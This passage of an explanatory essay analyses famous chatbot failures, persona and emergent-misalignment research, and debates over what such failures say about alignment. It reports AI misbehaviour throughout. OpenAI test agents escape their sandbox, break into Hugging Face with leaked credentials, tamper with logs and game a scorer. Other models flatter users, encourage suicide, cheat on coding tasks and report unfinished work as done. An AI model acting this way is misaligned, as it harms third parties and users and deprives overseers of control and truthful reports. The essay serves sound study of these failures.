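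The sample also excludes some of the conversations that matter most here. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out Temporary Chats, which aren't saved to a user's ChatGPT history and which someone with an embarrassing or frightening problem might well choose. The simulation generates only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show a model gradually making its own behaviour worse, although early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

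Outsiders can't check these rates directly, because OpenAI and its competitors generally can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to catch a large increase in a common failure. But people who know that strangers will read their conversations are probably less likely to confide in a chatbot for weeks, so WildChat may contain few conversations like the ones in the lawsuits.

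## Whether the five cases share a cause

The table compares the five cases on the points that might reveal a common cause.

| Case | How far the user provoked it | Spread while live | Layer at fault | Who discovered it | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | From not at all (the Avatar question) to two hours of probing | Unknown, mostly in long conversations | Probably post-training, made worse by long conversations and web search | Users, some of them months earlier in India | Covered harmful content, mostly with a polite simulated user |
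| Gemini | No visible provocation | One known message of this kind | Unknown | The student and his sister | No public information |
| GPT-4o update | No provocation needed | Common for about four days | Reward signals, according to OpenAI, and perhaps the system prompt | Users, after some testers had felt uneasy | No test for sycophancy |
| Grok | From a request to identify a woman to open goading | Public replies over 16 hours, number unknown | System prompt, according to xAI, and probably the model too | Users on X | No public information |
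| Long ChatGPT conversations | Users described delusions or suicidal thoughts, in one case perhaps partly as fiction | Unknown share of users in crisis | Safety training that weakens in long conversations | Users, families and reporters | Covered explicit questions about suicide and health |

Users revealed all five failures. Where the company has described its tests, those tests neglected the conditions that mattered. Microsoft rarely simulated an argument, and OpenAI didn't measure flattery or, at first, test conversations that lasted hours. This pattern is partly a selection effect, because failures that companies catch before release don't become famous cases.

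In four of the cases, the chatbot also went along with the tone or ideas in its input. Bing got angry when users did, GPT-4o praised whatever plan it received, Grok matched the tone of hateful threads, and ChatGPT adopted users' delusions. Gemini is the exception, since nothing in a quiz about ageing called for wishing the user dead.

Other differences make it hard to explain all five cases by a single cause. Bing quarrelled with a user who had the year right, while GPT-4o agreed with users who were wrong, so eagerness to please can't explain both. Grok and GPT-4o became much worse after their companies made changes and improved when the companies reversed them, whereas Bing and ChatGPT got worse within individual conversations. No one reward signal or system prompt could have caused all these failures. The chatbots might still share a weakness that different events exposed.

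### One character among many

Some explanations of individual cases already suggest what that weakness might be. Karnofsky thought Bing was acting out a story, and someone guessed that Gemini had reached the point in a science-fiction plot where the machine snaps. Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), present a general version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because predicting a novel or a forum thread means predicting what the people in it will say next. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant, but further training or an unusual context can still bring out the others.

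Under this hypothesis, the probability of a reply is a weighted sum over characters:

P(reply) = w₁ × P₁(reply) + w₂ × P₂(reply) + …

where wᵢ is the weight of character i given the text so far, and Pᵢ(reply) is the probability that this character would write the reply.

Suppose there are only two characters, a polite assistant with a weight of 0.9999 and a hostile one with a weight of 0.0001. The hostile character insults the user in half of its sentences, and the assistant does so in one sentence out of 2,000. By Bayes' rule, one insult multiplies the odds of the hostile character by 1,000, which raises its weight to about 9%. A second insult raises it to 99%. A sentence without an insult only halves the odds, so it takes about ten such sentences to cancel one insult. These numbers are invented, but they show how a change of character could be sudden and hard to reverse.

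The hypothesis could also connect failures that began in training, in the system prompt and in the conversation. Training would change the weights for every conversation, as in the GPT-4o update. Grok's system prompt would change them while it was in use, and an argument with Bing would change them until the user cleared the conversation.

The persona hypothesis can explain almost any statement after the event, because there is nearly always some character who would have said it, such as a flatterer for GPT-4o or a neo-Nazi for Grok. Finding a character that fits therefore doesn't test the hypothesis. A test needs a prediction that could turn out false, and several groups have run experiments of this kind.

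### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers recommended enslaving humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

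Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and only 4.7% for an open coding model from the Qwen family. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour also varies across questions. They could partly predict the alignment scores of different answers from the model's internal activity before the harmful training, which suggests that the training builds on something already in the model.

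The persona hypothesis explains why training a model on insecure code should lead it to talk of slavery. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, so training on such answers makes a malicious character more likely. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, writing it is just following instructions, so training on the same code should do little harm. Marks and colleagues report that this is what happens. Drake and Eberstadt saw the same effect in a general-purpose Qwen model, where changing the request this way cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero.

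Their other results fit the persona hypothesis less neatly. When they trained only a small add-on to the model, a common way to save computing power, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they updated all of the model's internal numbers on the same insecure code, only 0.3% were. The examples give the same evidence about the character's motives in both cases, so the hypothesis alone doesn't predict the difference. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that adopting a bad character is a shortcut to writing insecure code, and that a full update has enough capacity to learn the task without it.

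The researchers also tried to keep a model from adopting the bad character by pushing its internal activity away from that character while they trained it on harmful medical advice. This roughly doubled the rate of misaligned answers, from about 24% to about 50%. So the bad behaviour in that experiment can't have depended on one villainous character that they could simply remove.

### Looking for the characters inside the model

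Behaviour alone can't show whether a model contains anything like a character, so *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines GPT-4o's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.

The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and checked which features became more active. They picked 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features, then amplified each candidate to see what the model would do. Ten had an especially strong effect on misbehaviour. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

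Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the badly trained copies behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed with it. It also supports the persona hypothesis's prediction that bad training strengthens characters the model learned from ordinary text.

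Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, depending on the model and subject. In a well-behaved Gemma model, amplifying one feature associated with requests to become an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant raised the rate to 62%. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect in the three models where the team tried them. But only 20% of the features that looked relevant had it, so a sinister label is not enough to show that a feature causes misalignment.

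Vetter and colleagues then retrieved web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them stories about villains and domination, and trained models on them. These documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The result for web documents is mildly reassuring about Grok, since the web now contains many articles about MechaHitler. However, Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of malign AI to the pretraining data made the resulting assistants worse. Text about bad AI may have more effect during pretraining than during brief later training.

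OpenAI found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although its behavioural test detected no misalignment at that level. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A company could therefore deploy a chatbot that has moved partway towards a bad character but still passes the company's tests.

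The other finding concerns a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI keeps for internal use and never trained to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues discovered that it sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. They think this probably came from training it to answer everything. Nobody intended this behavior, so it resembles a real unprompted failure more closely than the behavior of the models trained on bad advice does. But the public never used this version, and its problems were confined to a few narrow areas.

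### Measuring a trait

Flattery is a trait rather than a whole character, and a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025) can measure traits separately. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers calculate it, starting from a plain-language description of the trait:

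v = (average activity in replies that show the trait) − (average activity in replies that do not)

Adding a multiple of the vector v to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that Chen's team also found that system prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can all move a model along the same vector.

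This is the most direct support for a weakness common to several of the cases. OpenAI blamed training for GPT-4o's flattery and xAI blamed instructions for Grok's antisemitism, but different causes can act through the same internal mechanism. OpenAI could also have used the vectors before release to compare the April update with its predecessor along the sycophancy vector, without waiting for users' opinions.

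Rewarding users' approval could strengthen sycophancy directly, so the update need not have turned GPT-4o into a different character. This explanation works equally well if the model contains no characters.

### Drift over long conversations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested whether an ordinary conversation can move a model away from its assistant character. They had three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and trickster. They recorded the average internal activity for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the default assistant's activity to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. A model's position on this axis shows how much its activity resembles the assistant's.

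The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models being tested stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or asked philosophical questions about AI. This happened regardless of which AI played the user.

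Some of the messages that caused drift disclosed emotional vulnerability, as did messages from ChatGPT users in crisis. Others pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, much as Roose did when he asked Bing about its "shadow self".

A model can drift from the assistant without becoming harmful. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon is likely to help with a crime. Lu and colleagues tested how drift relates to harm by giving the models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The correlation between a model's position after the first turn and its rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers.

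To check whether drift causes harm, the researchers prevented it. Their method, activation capping, leaves the model alone while its position is normal and pushes it back when it drifts too far:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), h·v is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula leaves a position of 7 unchanged and adds 2 to a position of 3.

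Capping reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without making either of the two tested models less capable. Those jailbreaks were adversarial, because they told the model to play a harmful character, but the researchers also replayed a few conversations in which nobody had asked for harm. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama spoke approvingly when a distressed user talked of leaving the world behind. With capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and Llama recognised serious distress.

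These conversations resemble the ones in the lawsuits more closely than the emergent misalignment experiments do, because no one had first trained the models to misbehave. But an AI or a researcher played the users, and Lu and colleagues used only open models less advanced than the leading commercial ones. A handful of replays also can't show how often drift leads to encouragement of suicide, or how often capping prevents it.

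One of their results conflicts with the two-character example. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. The researchers conclude that position depends more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. In one test, Qwen began in the role of an insider-trading broker and returned to its normal range after a series of practical questions. It had gone along with every earlier request, but it then refused to help with a fake passport about half the time.

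If Bing had worked like this, it would have stayed hostile mainly because people kept arguing with it, and a user could have calmed it down by changing the subject. Changing the subject would have helped less if Branwen is right that Bing kept going after a bad reply because it had never learned to recover. Microsoft could have tested the two explanations in 2023 by inserting an ordinary search question into hostile conversations.

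### Errors without a direction

The rival hypothesis is that these failures have no direction, and that a chatbot which threatens a user is malfunctioning rather than playing a villain. Google's description of Gemini's reply as "non-sensical" points this way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a way to measure how inconsistent a model's errors are. They split the error into two parts:

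error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ when it repeats the same task. A student who picks the same wrong option each time they answer an exam question has high bias, and one who guesses differently each time has high variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

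The measure is easy to apply to insults. Score a polite reply 0 and an insult 1, so that the intended score is always 0, and rerun one conversation many times. If a share p of the replies are insults, the average score is p, which gives

bias² = p²

variance = p × (1 − p)

error = p² + p × (1 − p) = p

error-incoherence = p × (1 − p) / p = 1 − p

Chatbot A from the first section, which insults any user with a probability of 1 in 100,000, has an error-incoherence of 0.99999, while Chatbot B, which insults the user whenever its trigger appears, has one of 0.

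Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

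The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the everyday meaning of "incoherent" makes the result sound more important than it is, and that larger models became more coherent, or stayed the same, in most of the experiments. In a reply, the research team accepted some of the criticism, including that the work overstated its implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term than "incoherence".

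*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

The insult example shows a more specific problem for unprompted failures, which is that a bad reply that rarely recurs when someone reruns the conversation has an error-incoherence close to 1, whatever the reply contains. If Gemini's message to Reddy occurred in one rerun out of a million, it would count as almost completely incoherent, even though its sentences were fluent and all attacked the same person.

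In its reply, the team distinguishes this from consistency within a single transcript, which the paper did not measure. Bing's failures were consistent within a transcript, because one hostile reply tended to lead to another. A failure can therefore start by chance and then continue in the same direction.

### Which explanation fits which case

The persona experiments show that a model can shift towards a harmful character after training, instructions or conversation, but not that this happened in any of the five cases. The incoherence experiments resemble the cases less, since they mostly tested models on exam questions and coding tasks rather than in conversations with the public.

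The persona hypothesis fits the long ChatGPT conversations best. Lu and colleagues produced similar failures with similar users, and the joint evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI found models that were cautious at first and later became encouraging. But a model that training has made too agreeable could behave the same way while staying in its assistant character. Replaying the conversations with OpenAI's models and measuring both the Assistant Axis and the sycophancy vector could help separate the two explanations.

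Grok's behavior also fits the persona hypothesis well. Instructions to be blunt, engaging and human, along with hateful threads, could have made a far-right internet troll a more likely character than a helpful assistant. Mowshowitz suspected emergent misalignment from training, but this is harder to reconcile with reports that Grok behaved normally in its private tab. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, and a similar problem in Grok would probably have shown up in the private tab too. Training could still have made Grok more prone to such behavior, but not enough to cause it without the instructions. Only xAI has the training data and the model that could settle this.

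Both explanations probably apply to Bing. Getting the year wrong and confusing the speakers look like plain errors, and a hostile character isn't needed to explain either. The threats and declarations of love that followed look much more like a character, which users recognised well enough to call by name. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could examine the model's internal activity, so the comparison is based on transcripts.

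The GPT-4o update fits the incoherence hypothesis worst, because flattery was its usual behaviour. Hägele and colleagues allow for this kind of failure by dividing bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers wanted. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the update is mostly the second kind of bias, since the model learned to do what it was rewarded for. Hägele and colleagues believed their own tasks contained no meaningful error of this second kind, so their results are little evidence of how common it is.

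Gemini's reply is the best candidate for an error that rarely recurs, because only one such message is known and nothing the student visibly wrote prompted it. But the persona hypothesis explains the wording better, since the message reads like a speech by a machine that hates humans. If Google still has that version of the model, it could rerun the conversation and record the model's internal activity. The recordings would show whether the model had left the assistant character before writing "This is for you, human" or afterwards.

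## What the failures show about alignment: four readings

Even if Google reran Reddy's conversation and found out exactly how Gemini came to write its message, people would still disagree about whether Gemini is well aligned. Some researchers think rare failures show what a model is really like. Others think they are slips by a basically well-meaning system. A third group thinks today's chatbots reveal little about the hardest part of the alignment problem, and a fourth thinks the failures that matter are common and boring. Much of the dispute is about how surprising the failures, and the far more numerous harmless conversations, would be if each view were true.

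### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely on the first than on the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hypothesis A against its rival B change like this:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

where P(observation | A), called a likelihood, is the probability of the observation if A is true. Suppose that A and B start at even odds, and that the observation had a probability of 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B. The new odds are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the probability of A rises from 50% to 60%. If both likelihoods were 0.9, the probability would stay at 50%, however well the observation fitted A.

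With hundreds of millions of users, a chatbot will almost certainly send someone an abusive message, whether it is well aligned and fails by accident or has bad hidden tendencies. The mere occurrence of a famous failure therefore favours neither hypothesis. The evidence has to come from how often failures happen, what triggers them and what they look like.

### Edge cases and strange drives

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same logic to discount good behaviour as evidence of alignment. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they contrast an AI that "deeply wants to be helpful" with one whose stranger drives happen to make it helpful under typical conditions. Both would be pleasant in a typical conversation, so we can tell them apart only in edge cases, and they write that "the edge cases look worrying".

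Their list includes Grok's antisemitism, GPT-4o's flattery and users whom chatbots drove into delusion. It also includes failures in laboratory and programming work. An early version of Claude Opus 4 left itself secret notes and tried to write self-propagating malware during tests. A user of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model cheated on coding tasks, apologised when he caught it, and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.

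They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and for most of prehistory human behaviour served that end fairly well. Then people invented contraception, and birth rates fell sharply. Someone who had watched only prehistoric humans would have had little reason to expect that. Similarly, developers train a model until it acts like a friendly assistant, so developers would see friendly behaviour in familiar conditions whatever drives the training had produced.

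In Bayesian terms, Yudkowsky and Soares put the likelihood of ordinary good behaviour close to 1 under both hypotheses. That seems right for a request to shorten a letter, which resembles thousands of training examples, but less clearly right for situations that training did not cover. Suppose that in each unfamiliar situation a well-meaning model behaves well 99% of the time and a model with strange drives does so 90% of the time. One failure then favours strange drives by 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1. One good outcome favours the well-meaning model by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Each good outcome is weak evidence, but about 24 of them are enough to cancel one failure.

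A list of failures is therefore incomplete without a count of the strange situations in which models behaved well, and nobody has made that count. Users put chatbots into odd situations all day, and most of these never make the news. But 24 similar conversations with grieving users provide little more evidence than one would, as is also true of tests built from a single template.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that they worry most about what an AI would do once it was powerful enough to get results it liked better than helping people. No amount of current data can answer that worry, because no chatbot has been in that position. Good behaviour so far might be equally likely whatever the model's drives are.

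A bigger weakness is that "strange drives" could produce almost any failure, so the hypothesis can't make any particular failure very probable. Suppose that strange drives could lead to 100 kinds of failure, each with a probability of 1%. On a rival view, models imitate characters from human writing, and this could lead to only five of those kinds, each with a probability of 20%. If one of those five occurs, it favours imitation by 20 to 1. An angry arguer, a flatterer and a far-right troll are all familiar human types, and the persona experiments give the imitation view some independent support.

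Some of the other examples from Yudkowsky and Soares look much less human. Language models that talk to each other can drift into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. These examples fit strange drives better than imitation. Even if imitation explains the five chatbot cases, that doesn't prove the models are well aligned, because a model that can slip into imitating a troll is not reliably doing what its developers intend.

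### Mistakes that developers can afford

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, took nearly the opposite view in late 2025. He described current models as "really nice and somewhat naive", like the world's smartest 12-year-old. Models had become better at following their developers' intentions as developers applied more reinforcement learning, which the older theory of AI risk expected to produce alien goals. He later quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which disputes his conclusion.

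Garriga-Alonso thinks that ordinary behaviour counts as evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. He argues that if a model wanted power, some of that reasoning would mention it, because models' reasoning reveals many other kinds of misbehaviour. He had not seen any model scheming to take over the world. So he puts the likelihood of such a clean record well below 1 if models have bad drives.

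Garriga-Alonso also reinterprets the laboratory failures. In one test, a model playing a stock trader traded illegally on inside information after its managers pressured it. When the instructions strongly discouraged such trades, the model almost never made them. He concludes that the model was trying to please its managers and misjudged what they wanted.

Readers of his argument raised two good objections. The first was that a model might never think about seizing power because it still plans too poorly for the idea to be useful, which would make the clean record likely on both hypotheses. The second was that models deceive people all the time in small ways. One reader had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones, then more of the same when he insisted on real ones. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document. The free version said it couldn't read the file,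 while a paid version gave a genuine short quotation before saying that it couldn't either. He interpreted the behavior as fumbling, while the reader considered it lying. The case doesn't show which interpretation is right, since a model guessing at the document's contents would also produce convincing quotations.

His other argument would work even if he were wrong about the models' intentions. He compares AI companies to engineers who learn from a collapsed bridge: "If Mecha-Hitler is misaligned, we learn what not to do next time." Like Christiano's low-stakes argument, this requires developers to notice an error and limit the harm before they fix it. The lesson must also carry over to the next model, and no single model must be so far ahead that nobody can correct it. Garriga-Alonso thinks the last condition will hold because new models need enormous capital and progress has been smooth.

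The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update fits his view, at least for the part of the flattery that users disliked. Evan Hubinger, who had called Bing Chat aggressively misaligned in 2023, answered that a model could do lasting damage without being able to take over the world. He argued that companies will use their models for safety research and to design the next generation, so a misaligned model could sabotage that research and pass its own aims on to its successor. People would then learn the wrong lesson from each mistake. His worry was about future models, but a more immediate test came in the summer of 2026.

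### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag.

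Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could fetch software packages from an internal OpenAI server. During training in May, the agents found that they could also use the server to leave files for other agents to read and to send requests to the internet, neither of which was intended.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and had set up another message board. Two days later one of them found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public. Over the following days the agents used the passwords, along with previously unknown security flaws, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

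*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one member of the safety group Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a way within four hours to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. Most of this effort was pointless, because the agents had read online that the scorer also checked how they found the flag, but OpenAI's version didn't.

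The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. So the damage was limited and the error was tolerable, as Garriga-Alonso would have predicted.

But the correction process worked badly. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The repair in early July fixed a server but did not change the agents' behaviour, which resumed almost immediately. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet.

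According to OpenAI, training had also reinforced attempts to probe hidden files and network settings, which became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Christiano's argument assumes that training scores errors as errors, but in this case it rewarded some of them.

The agents did little harm partly because they were only trying to get answers to a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). That supports Garriga-Alonso's view that models lack malice, although lacking malice doesn't make them well-intentioned. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the intended scope, then weighed this against reaching its goal. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done much more harm in those 54 days.

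People immediately disagreed about how much to conclude from all this. In the exchanges in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, they disagreed mostly about likelihoods. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training. If so, the break-in was likely whether or not such training works, so it is not evidence that the training fails. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, pointed out that this was only a guess. Shlegeris also thought the attack might have happened even with alignment training, since released models also cheat.

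Alexander made a similar point about the limited damage. He thought the economist Tyler Cowen was wrong to find it reassuring. If forecasters warn of a hurricane and the first cloud brings light rain, the rain is no reason to expect a mild hurricane. The first incident is likely to do little harm whether the later ones are mild or severe.

The lesson also may not carry over to later models. Fiora Starlight, whom Alexander quotes, blames GPT-4o's flattery, the faults of OpenAI's o3 model and the break-in on the same mistake. She thinks OpenAI keeps optimising for a target it can measure and neglects the values the model picks up along the way. According to Alexander, the more common view is that all the big companies are about equally reckless and OpenAI was unlucky to be first.

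Evidence from these agents applies only partly to chatbots. The agents had tools, worked for days on tasks that were often impossible, and ran under reduced safeguards. A chatbot that insults or flatters someone is only writing text in a conversation. Both cases involve training that rewards whatever a grader can measure, and a company that didn't act on what its own staff had noticed.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major one and "might be the last one we get". Gwern Branwen had earlier objected to the term in the discussion of Bing Chat, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who already doubts the danger can call the same event a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. His example was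 the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which killed nobody but caused a huge backlash, while several more serious accidents are now obscure.

Under Bayes' rule, how much the break-in should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely they think it was if companies are losing control of their agents than if they are not. If Cotra put the probability at 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the break-in would multiply her odds that companies are losing control by six. A sceptic who thinks that impossible tasks and weak safeguards would have led to a break-in either way should barely change his mind. Citing the break-in again won't settle their disagreement, but they could make progress by stating in advance what they expect to happen when OpenAI repeats the test with a model that has had full alignment training.

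### Good alignment so far, harder problems later

By 2025 Hubinger led a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, and he had a much better opinion of chatbots than he did at the time of Bing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He would find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical human. Anthropic makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also argues that alignment is still unsolved, which is not good publicity for the company.

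Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah. Alignment might be like building the steam engine, where engineers could fix faults as they appeared, or like the Apollo programme. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away faults they can easily detect. He thinks there is still little evidence against the Apollo level of difficulty, because developers have faced only the easy version of the problem.

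It is easy because a person can still read a transcript and judge whether the model behaved well, so developers can tell whether a fix has worked. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on the same question, argues that once people can't follow a model's actions on many tasks, developers will be trying to improve a score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust.

Hubinger also expects the failures to change. A model can play an AI from fiction, or it can play its best guess at how a real superintelligent AI would behave. Current models are bad at the second, so their misbehaviour tends to be melodramatic, such as blackmail. As models become more capable, training could favour the second kind of character, which would be much better at hiding if it were misaligned. This is why he told Garriga-Alonso that he was worried by "just how over-the-top current examples of misalignment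 are". A chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler is easy to catch, but that may only mean that nobody has yet seen a capable misaligned model.

The melodramatic failures can't be strong evidence for this theory, though, because people in 2025 would notice the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones whether alignment later becomes hard or stays easy. Hubinger's worry depends on his argument about capability and would be much the same without Grok's posts.

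His view has changed with the evidence, however. In early 2024 he put the chance that pretraining alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 5% to 10%. Developers have since trained much larger models without seeing this, and he has lowered the figure to 1% to 5%. A drop from 7.5% to 3%, the midpoints of the two ranges, implies that he considers these observations about 2.6 times as likely if pretraining alone doesn't lead to catastrophic misalignment as if it does.

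Garriga-Alonso gives the best reply to Hubinger. He expects bad characters to remain roughly human, and therefore recognisable, because pretraining data contains no writing by real superintelligences. He also expects each aligned model to help supervise the next, which will be only slightly smarter. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope but thinks the gap between generations keeps growing, because AI progress is exponential.

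Another commenter pointed out that whether the gap between generations grows depends on the unit. If models can handle tasks of one hour, then two, then four, the gaps in hours grow, but each generation is still one doubling ahead of the last. Settling the question requires measuring what share of a stronger model's errors a weaker overseer catches, and whether that share falls from one generation to the next, rather than looking at the shape of a graph.

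The Hugging Face break-in, unlike the chatbot cases, bears on a different route to catastrophe, in which developers train models on long tasks that reward gathering resources and influence. Hubinger gave this route his highest probability, 20% to 25%, in 2024, and wrote in 2025 that such training had hardly begun. The following July, some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

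The models were still easy to catch in one sense, because they wrote down what they were doing. Beth Barnes of METR, whom Alexander also quotes, praised OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, since punishing bad thoughts could teach a model to hide them. This was the easy version of the problem, with the evidence in plain English, and OpenAI still took weeks to act. The incident is a reason to be less confident than Hubinger was that developers would not fail at this level of difficulty.

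### Common failures on work that is hard to check

A few months before the break-in, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, argued that people were looking for misalignment in the wrong place. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early while claiming to have finished, played down problems and presented poor work as a success. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task.

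His examples are undramatic. He asked one model to set up some new computers with an existing script. The script reported errors, but the model told him that the job was done. When he later found that the computers didn't work and asked about it, the model acknowledged that the script had failed. In another case, he had several agents work on the same problem and asked another model to merge their solutions. That model didn't clearly mention that the best-scoring solution was blatant cheating, but said so immediately when he asked.

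Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that training rewarded results that looked good to a grader, especially on tasks where the results were hard to check, and that the models learned a collection of habits that earn such rewards. He doesn't think the models have a coherent hidden goal or sabotage work on purpose.

This is the edge-case argument of Yudkowsky and Soares with a better edge case. A model that tries to do the job and a model that tries to look as if it has done the job will behave almost identically when the user can check the result, but differently on tasks where the user can't. Such tasks are also common enough for people to repeat them and count the failures, which nobody can do with a single message to a student in Michigan.

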